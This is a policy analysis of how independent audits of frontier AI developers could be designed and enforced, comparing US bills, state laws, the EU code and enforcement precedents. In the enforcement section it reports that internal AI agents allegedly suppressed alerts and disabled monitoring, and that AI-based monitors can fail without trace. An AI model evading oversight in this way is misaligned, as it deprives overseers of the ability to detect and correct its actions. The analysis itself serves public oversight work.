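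Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may speak to auditors. A law could go further by requiring an approved channel for speaking to them, allowing private interviews and barring retaliation against anyone who used the channel as instructed. Such rules would have helped protect OpenAI's secrets if its account is right, and might have protected the researchers' jobs if theirs is. METR asked developers on 14 October to allow private interviews with staff, but a voluntary promise would protect employees less than a law.

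### Five remedies

Each common remedy protects only some parts of independence.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it leaves open | Effect in a small market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool funded by a levy on developers | Payment | Who picks the reviewer | Needs no extra reviewers |
| Assignment by a regulator | Appointment and dismissal | Whether the developer cooperates | Possible without a lottery |
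| Rotation | Distance from a long-standing client | Payment and the choice of successor | Wastes scarce knowledge of each company |
| Ban on other services | Other business | Career moves, and free computing unless the ban covers it | May exclude some of the best-informed reviewers |
| Duty to publish | Publication | What the reviewer decided not to pursue | Possible, with security redactions |

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, favours funding AI reviewers with pooled money from companies and governments. She compares AI reviewers to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two such agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies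 seemed to have more business at stake. Anthropic also supports pooled funding.

Large developers could afford the levy. Ten reviews a year would cost $10 million at $1 million each, the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately deep review. That is 0.2% of the $5 billion in revenue above which the FRONTIER Act would require licensed reviewers. But reviewers would still compete to please developers if each developer could choose from an approved list. A pool therefore works best when someone other than the developer assigns the reviewer, as in Gujarat.

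Having a regulator assign reviewers also has drawbacks. OpenAI chose to invite METR back and give it more data, and it might have been less generous to a reviewer it had not wanted. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. A regulator that assigned reviewers would need to give them a legal right to evidence, because they could not rely on the developer's goodwill. The developer should be able to object to a reviewer who has a conflict of interest, but not to one who is known to be strict.

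Rotation is the weakest of the five remedies when used alone. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, and in AI, each new reviewer would need months to learn how a company worked. Changing the lead reviewer every few years while keeping the same reviewing organisation would preserve more of that knowledge.

A duty to publish would prevent a developer from withholding a report, as MORSECORP did with its consultant's low score. If the developer and the reviewer disagreed about a redaction, the regulator should decide, since it would have the full report. Anthropic's agreement lets METR complain publicly about a redaction, but readers cannot judge the complaint without seeing the missing text.

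### Too few reviewers to be strict

The main objection to strict independence is that it could exclude nearly everyone able to do the work. People often learn how frontier developers operate by working for one, and reviewers need access to the developers' models to do their work. A law that barred anyone who had recently worked for a developer, advised it or used its free computing might exclude METR. The replacement could be a consultancy that has no ties to the industry and knows little about where to look for problems.

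This objection about the supply of reviewers applies much more to some independence requirements than to others. A regulator that takes over appointment, payment and dismissal excludes nobody, because the same people can do the same work under a different contract. Giving reviewers control over publication doesn't exclude anyone either. Bans on past employment and other business do reduce the supply of reviewers, and the law could introduce them gradually.

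At first, reviewers could disclose their ties and stay out of decisions about their own past work. For example, a METR employee who had advised a developer on its safety policy could test the developer's monitor while a colleague assessed the policy. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and reviewers in either direction. A short ban on reviewers joining a developer they have just reviewed would remove an obvious temptation to favour a future employer, without excluding former developer employees who want to become reviewers.

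The supply of reviewers will also depend on how they are paid and treated. A levy that guaranteed several years of work would give new organisations a reason to train staff, but contracts that developers could cancel would not. Until there are enough reviewers, a regulator could assign METR and its few peers to the developers with the most dangerous models and accept less frequent reviews of other developers.

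## The legal designs compared

No law or bill compared here would let a regulator assign private reviewers to developers, as the Gujarat experiment did for factories. Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit of frontier developers, but the requirement does not start until 2028. As of early December 2026, the main federal bills had not passed, and California and the European Union had chosen schemes that developers need not join. Any federal bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers.

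### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 in July 2026. Under the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, would publish a report on each new model it releases and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
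- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outsider each year to audit whether it had done so.
- A "very large" developer, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private reviewer with a licence from the Commerce Department.

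The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top group contains about five companies. It also welcomes the fix to a loophole in a June draft that would have let a rich laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. The fix is only partial. Such a laboratory would now have to report on its models and incidents, but it could spend $5 billion on a dangerous model and not be required to have a framework or an audit until its sales passed $50 million.

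The auditor who conducts the yearly audit needs relevant competence but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the information reasonably necessary, though it can require the auditor to read files on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

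The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a model worth $2 billion a year to its users would pass easily, even though the damage might fall on people who never used it. The bill therefore lets reviewers decide how much danger is acceptable, without setting a fixed limit.

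An IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so a developer could not keep a bad result to itself the way MORSECORP did. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.

The bill is weaker at the next step, getting developers to make corrections. It would fine a developer for refusing access, missing a report or misleading the government, but not for rejecting a recommended correction. The new Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the scheme could partly fill this gap, because the bill calls for regulations on when correction becomes compulsory. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend its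 development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and afterwards for renewable periods of 90 days. However, a model could be inadequately protected for a long time without posing an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. That would suit a future in which ordinary companies spend billions on AI, but it is poorly suited to the trend AISI measured, in which cheaper open-weight models catch up with the leading models' cyber capability within months.

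#### State laws under the federal bill

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A court might ask whether existing duties count as new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, so the bill is almost certainly meant to reach existing laws. The June draft covered more state laws than the July clause but would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. The July clause has no end date.

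Illinois would require an audit of a company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million of AI spending over three years. The federal bill would not, because the company's spending is too low, and it would also stop Illinois from requiring one.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Illinois audit would probably still apply to that company. The outline did not include bill text, and someone would still have to decide which of two different laws is more protective. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the revision would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not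 agreed to the changes. He had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The Act follows the pattern of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and adds an annual independent audit. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out the audit as the significant further step.

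The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer. According to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

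The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so the law has the same weakness as the early FTC privacy orders. Illinois goes further than SB 53 by requiring an auditor to check compliance before anyone suspects a breach.

Illinois has passed an audit law while Congress is still drafting one. Whether the first audits happen depends on which of the two versions of the federal bill passes, if either does.

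### California's optional verifiers

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state designation for IVOs. These IVOs share a name with the federal bill's reviewers but have a different legal role. The statute explicitly does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an IVO. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year the IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but the report need not include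 anything it found at a developer.

A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two laws regulate the people who sell reviews but do not require anyone to buy one.

Earlier versions of SB 813 gave the state a larger role. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a new commission would have written two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The final law dropped the commission, and the agency must now draw on existing standards where it can. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, as the bill's source.

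The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, called it a landmark that establishes independent evaluations of AI, while his office describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. Both descriptions are fair, but a developer can still choose to certify itself. The laws may still matter if Illinois auditors, insurers or large customers start looking for a California designation, which would increase the supply of reviewers before any law requires them.

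### The European code and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. Meta declined to sign it that year, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs.

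Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from becoming a ban, which opponents of compulsory review fear, but it also gives reluctant developers a reason to search less thoroughly.

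The outside evaluator tests the model, so the code provides less external checking of how the company is run. The developer chooses the evaluator and decides what to do with the results. The European Commission can fine developers that break the underlying law, a power that took effect in August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to a programme review because it concerns the signatories' internal controls, but no regulator or statute backs it. A company that drops its auditor under the accord has to explain itself to the public and perhaps to the FTC, whereas a European signatory that drops its outside tests has to persuade the Commission that it is complying in some other way.

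### Government testing before release

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make the government the reviewer. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) their models and information about training, safety tests and release plans. According to MeriTalk, a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, unless the agency missed its deadline of at most 60 days.

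President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up the June 2026 scheme, under which similar testing is voluntary. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or permits, so a developer can release a model even if it dislikes the government's findings.

Government testers have security clearances and can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of real attacks. No developer pays them or can decline to renew their contract. Their weakness as reviewers of governance is that they examine a product shortly before launch. The NSA could find that a model is dangerous without learning that the developer ignores its own alerts or that staff have been using the model for months.

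The two main federal bills could also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, unless another law expressly refers to the section on those orders. If Congress passed both bills without such a reference, a developer could argue that the NSA had no power to hold back the developer's most dangerous models.

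### An industry body on the model of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Its member firms fund it, and a broker that deals with the public generally has to belong. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules.

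An AI version would require every developer above a legal threshold to join and pay a yearly fee. The body's own staff would examine members' governance programmes against common rules, so developers could not choose their examiners or set their own tests. That would address two of the main weaknesses in the privacy orders. The fees could also pay for higher salaries than a government agency can offer.

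The FINRA model suits finance better than frontier AI because FINRA has thousands of members and no single member pays for much of its budget. If five developers paid nearly all of an AI body's budget, two of them could threaten it by objecting together. The developers would also employ most of the experts who could write its rules. A public agency would have to appoint a majority of the body's board and set the fees.

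The body would also need a government agency to supervise it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise such power unsupervised. A voluntary industry body would avoid this legal problem, but its members could leave whenever an examination went badly.

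### The designs side by side

| Design | Who is covered | What is reviewed | Who reviews | Who appoints and pays | What is published | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Developers above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework | A competent outsider without a licence | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Possible fines for breaking the framework |
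| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Developers above $5 billion and $10 billion | Whether the framework, governance and safeguards are adequate | A licensed private body | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Recommended corrections; an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Frontier developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the developer's own framework | A qualified outsider | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | The Attorney General can sue over breaches of the Act |
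| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | No developer has to take part | Whatever the developer commissions | A designated IVO or registered auditor | The developer | No findings that the state requires | Nothing automatic |
| EU code of practice (voluntary, tied to a law) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model's dangers | A qualified independent evaluator | The developer | Summaries, where they help to manage the risk | The developer weighs it; the Commission can act on breaches of the law |
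| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Internal controls | An external auditor or evaluator | The developer | Nothing that anyone can compel | No penalty under the accord |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Developers of models that Commerce's regulations would define | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | The NSA | The government | Probably little, for security reasons | Release generally waits for the developer to follow recommendations |
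| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Developers that volunteer | The model's capabilities | Government agencies | The government | Probably little, for security reasons | No power to block release |
| FINRA-type body (an idea) | Every developer above a legal threshold | Compliance with common rules | The body's own examiners | The body appoints them; members' fees pay | Rules and disciplinary decisions | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

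In all six designs where private reviewers assess individual companies, the developer appoints and pays the reviewer. Congress or a state could change that without redesigning the rest of the scheme. The FRONTIER Act already requires IVOs to be licensed, so an amendment could let the Under Secretary pick each developer's IVO from the list of licence holders and collect the fee.

### Ninety days at one developer

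Over the past three years, a hypothetical American developer has earned $8 billion in revenue, including more than $500 million last year, and spent $15 billion on AI. It has signed both the European code and the accord. On 7 December 2026, its tests show that an unreleased model has crossed the cyber threshold in its safety framework. Several hundred employees already use the model. The 90 days end on 7 March 2027.

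Current law does not require any outsider to examine anything in that time. Illinois law requires the developer to follow a published framework from 1 January, but its first Illinois audit is more than a year away. California's SB 53 requires regular summaries of risks from internal use, so the next one should cover the model. The two new California laws require nothing of the developer. The European code calls for a full assessment before the model goes on sale in Europe, so the company has a reason to start looking for an evaluator but no deadline while the model is used only internally. Under the accord, the developer should have an auditor, who may or may not examine this model by March. Under Executive Order 14409, it can offer the government access but does not have to.

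If Congress had passed the American AI Security Act and its regulations were in force, the developer could go on using the model internally without telling the NSA. To be sure of releasing it on 7 March, the developer would have to submit the model by 6 January, to allow for a full 60-day review. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would not apply to the model either. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but as Broadband Breakfast points out, it covers only systems that a company offers to others.

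The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the bills that would bring in an outside reviewer while the model remained internal. With the scheme fully working, the 90 days might go like this:

1. The IVO learns of the test result on day 5. The bill lets it request any necessary records, but does not expressly require the developer to volunteer the news.
2. On day 10, the IVO concludes that its last favourable finding no longer holds. It has seven days to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer.
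3. The developer replies by day 24 with the corrections it plans to make, and the IVO gives its opinion of them by day 31.
4. By day 38, the Under Secretary has the reply and the opinion. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.
5. If the IVO had found an imminent catastrophic risk on day 10, it would have referred the matter to the Commerce Secretary by day 13, and an order could have stopped employees from using the model.

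The developer would also owe the government a summary of internal risks during the period, since these are due every three months unless the two agree on another schedule. That is far more than any law now requires. But the first step depends on the reviewer asking the right question. Requiring the developer to notify the IVO within a few days of any threshold being crossed would be a simple improvement.

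The scheme would take years to reach that point. If the bill had become law on 7 December 2026, regulations on frameworks and licensing would be due in June 2027, and the framework and first yearly audit that December. A very large developer would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If that licence came in October 2027, the developer could wait until October 2028, and the first assessment might not arrive until April 2029. The emergency power is the only important part without a built-in delay. In the imagined 90 days, the government could therefore have ordered the developer to stop using the model, but would have had no IVO to advise it on whether to do so.

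An existing FINRA-type body could send examiners in the first week. Creating one would probably take at least as long as licensing IVOs, because it would need members, staff and rules before it could examine anyone.

### Private verification and public capacity

Supporters of private verification bodies point first to the government's lack of technical staff. METR's recent donation commitments alone are more than four times CAISI's budget. A private body can pay staff more, hire faster and specialise. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract biological or cyber testing to another organisation while remaining responsible for the whole assessment.

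They also expect private bodies to keep up with the technology better than a rulebook could. Under the bill, a licence applicant proposes its own tests and explains how it will update them. The Under Secretary approves the plan and can revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete. Several IVOs could try different approaches at once, which is useful when nobody knows the right one.

But developers choose among those approaches, and they may prefer the least demanding. The bill requires every plan to be adequate, but it does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO when the contract ends. An IVO can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable protection, but not if it identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy that the developer ignored. This gives reviewers a strong reason to put doubts in writing. It may also lead them to recommend every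 precaution they can think of, which would make the important recommendations harder to find.

A deeper objection is that private verification leaves the government less able to judge AI for itself. An IVO's staff would spend years inside AI developers learning how they work, while officials would learn from reports. Officials would still have to decide whether an IVO's methods were adequate, which takes nearly as much expertise as using them. The best officials might leave for the IVOs, and Congress might see the private system as a reason to cut the public one.

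As a partial defence, the bill would let officials see the full assessments and the evidence behind them, order repeat assessments and convene expert panels on licences. A government that has to rely on developers' own certificates sees much less. Funding is the more serious problem, because the fees the bill collects from large developers cover only the cost of the registration scheme. Supervising the IVOs would depend on Congress providing funds each year, so the agency could end up issuing licences that it lacked the staff to police. Extending the fee to cover supervision and government repeats of a sample of the IVOs' tests would answer much of the objection.

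Gottheimer's design avoids the problem by building expertise inside the NSA. But an agency with 60 days per model could not also review how each company is run. The two kinds of work would complement each other if private bodies examined the programme all year and government testers checked the most dangerous capabilities. The government could then compare an IVO's report with its own evidence.

### Agreement on audits, disagreement on bills

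Outside audits have broad support in principle. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already back third-party auditing. Many of these supporters have opposed particular bills, usually because of how the bills would affect state laws.

Among developers, OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that OpenAI has also endorsed the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois as a route to a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". The two positions are consistent if OpenAI's main aim is a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that Anthropic and Microsoft have floated ideas similar to the federal bill's, but Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which suggests that it wants different terms. Companies that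 support audits in general can still bargain over who appoints the auditor and how much is made public.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, prioritises uniform rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its president, Matt Schruers, argued on 1 December that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. That concern is reasonable for many AI laws but weak here, because Illinois audits only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI.

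Legislators disagree within both parties. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised it for sparing start-ups. Another co-sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, although that draft also contained outside audits (DLA Piper, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). Lieu is writing his own testing and auditing bill and has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones.

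State lawmakers have mostly objected to losing their powers. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze on state laws. One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, does want the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The July bill replaced the freeze with a narrower clause that never expires, but Fiefia was still criticising a three-year freeze in December. For someone with his priorities, the new clause is better on child safety, which it leaves to the states, but arguably worse on frontier risk.

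Civil society groups that favour audits differ over how much of the bill to accept. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far but wanted further changes, according to Capitol Releases. ARI takes a similar position in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that audits aimed at catastrophic risk may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, a gap that a stronger clause on state laws would not fix.

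Sceptics of regulation also disagree about audits. The Cato Institute welcomes them when companies choose their own, and would leave punishment to the courts. The Trump administration has promoted audits as a promise under the accord, but opposed a state's attempt to make lighter duties law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill. The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports, and it died in the state Senate.

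Trahan's revision may win over Democrats who disliked the original clause on state laws, but it could lose the support of Obernolte and the companies that wanted a single national rule. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an audit law would need at least four Republican senators. It would also need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

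## Enforcement after a false certificate or a bad review

A false statement pays when the company's gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. News reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*), an amount OpenAI would take in over about 40 minutes. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For a company of OpenAI's size, 3% is about $390 million.

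Suppose a false certificate lets such a company release a model a month early, and the extra month is worth $50 million.

| Maximum fine for one violation | Expected fine if discovery is 10% likely | Expected fine if discovery is 50% likely | Chance of discovery at which lying stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | None; lying pays even if discovery is certain |
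| An earlier version of SB 53: $10 million | $1 million | $5 million | None |
| EU AI Act: $390 million | $39 million | $195 million | About 13% |

External review can raise the chance of discovery, but it does not change the penalty. If review raised that chance from 10% to 50%, the expected European fine would grow by $156 million and the Californian one by $400,000. Adding an audit duty to SB 53 would therefore do little to deter a rich company unless the legislature also raised the fine. According to the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

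The Californian total could be higher because the fine applies to each violation, but the clause does not specify how to count them. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties over GPT-5.3-Codex could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Even with a 50% chance of discovery, a court would have to count 100 violations for the expected fines to cancel a $50 million gain. Companies also fear lawsuits and lost customers, which the table leaves out.

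External review can make punishment less likely, because a favourable report is useful evidence for a company that relies on SB 53's good-faith exemption. A regulator would then have to show that the company misled its reviewer or knew the report was wrong.

Once a lie is discovered, a fine still requires a rule clear enough for the regulator to prove a breach, and a regulator with the staff and the will to bring a case. If the chances of discovery, proof and action are each 50%, a fine follows one time in eight. The expected European fine is then just under $49 million, which is still less than the company gains by lying.

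### Local Law 144 and the breaches nobody noticed

New York City has required independent audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have them audited every year for racial and sex bias, publish the results and notify job applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%).

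Employers without a published report had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. An employer without a published report might have no such tool, might consider itself exempt, or might be hiding a bad result, so outsiders had no way to count the employers that had not complied.

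The published reports may not be typical either. In nearly all of them, the selection rate for the group the tool selected least often was at least 80% of the rate for the group it selected most often, which meets a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Employers with worse figures had a reason not to publish them, because publishing an audit gave no protection from a discrimination lawsuit. Such a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's maximum fine for one continuing violation, which was $547,500 a year.

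In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department responsible relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

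If all 17 were real and the department found one, it detected about 6% of them. At that rate, the expected fine for an employer that broke the law every day for a year would be at most $32,000, and less if the department never looked at the employer's audit. The department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, although both were available. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

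A frontier AI law can avoid part of this problem. If the law uses revenue to define who is covered, outsiders can list the companies that owe a report. New York City kept no central collection of reports, but Illinois requires developers to send the full report to the state, so an official there will at least notice when one is missing.

A false report that arrives on time is harder to catch. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators, including METR, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Those monitors can fail without leaving a trace. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report in October that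 agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A reviewer who samples only the surviving logs could miss those events.

### LabMD and duties too vague to enforce

LabMD was a small medical laboratory in Atlanta. An employee installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal data of about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" data security programme and have an outsider assess it. LabMD had stopped operating by then, but it challenged the order. A federal appeals court threw out the order in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018).

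The court assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unlawful but objected to the remedy, and used a hypothetical dispute to explain why. In it, the FTC asks a judge to punish LabMD because its programme lacks a particular safeguard. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs it, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The order never mentions the safeguard, so the judge cannot find that LabMD disobeyed a clear command. If the judge adds the safeguard to the order, the FTC can return the next month to seek another, and the court ends up managing the company's security.

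The FTC has since written more specific orders. The ruling is binding precedent only for federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and it concerns orders to a particular company. A legislature can still impose a general duty of reasonable care, as the law of negligence does. But the kind of dispute the court imagined could easily arise over a duty to keep "adequate" AI safeguards, since experts disagree more about those than about data security.

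When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). That phrase alone is too loose for a judge to tell whether OpenAI had to delay a particular model.

External review can help with the vagueness of a general statutory standard. A reviewer who finds the safeguards inadequate can list what is missing, and the regulator can then order the company to supply each item by a given date. The statute keeps its standard, which doesn't go out of date, and the company receives an order specific enough for a court to enforce. This works only if the regulator can make the reviewer's recommendations binding, a power the FRONTIER Act leaves to later regulations.

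### Regulators without expert staff

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that recent American proposals assume a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, and that no such body exists. They want Congress to create one. The expertise and the enforcement powers are now in different agencies. CAISI tests models on a small budget but cannot punish anyone. The FTC can sue, but it also handles fraud, mergers and privacy across the whole economy.

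Without a suitable law, officials have used tools made for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. This approach was fast, which few of the bills would ensure, but Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent and less stable than a statute.

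The European Commission has much clearer powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information, even if the company was only negligent. Its AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research funding and on encouraging businesses to use AI.

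The Commission could use these powers against developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, so a fine by early December would have been unusually quick. Its case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, took two years from the opening of formal proceedings to a fine. If a case over a false certificate took that long, the AI model it covered could be several generations old by the end.

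In an executive order of 18 September 2026, California Governor Newsom brought forward the deadline for the state's rules on independent verification organisations (IVOs) to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq. He also asked experts to consider placing IVO staff inside frontier developers.

The state has to compete for those experts with the companies it regulates. One of Ziosi's collaborators on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has gone to OpenAI. A regulator that cannot match the companies' salaries could still hire outside experts with no ties to the developer for individual cases.

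### Broken promises as deception

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. The Cato Institute argues on this basis that the White House accord is enforceable.

The argument is strongest if a signatory tells customers that an outside auditor has checked its controls when no auditor has. It is weaker if the company only promises "robust" controls, because it can defend almost any arrangement as robust. The company could also argue that a pledge about board committees, made at the White House, never influenced anyone's decision to buy its products. If a company openly withdraws from the accord, its customers have no reason to be misled afterwards.

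Even a clear win for the FTC may cost the company little at first. A first FTC case usually ends in an order without a fine, as Facebook's did in 2012, so there is often no immediate fine to deter a company from breaking a voluntary promise.

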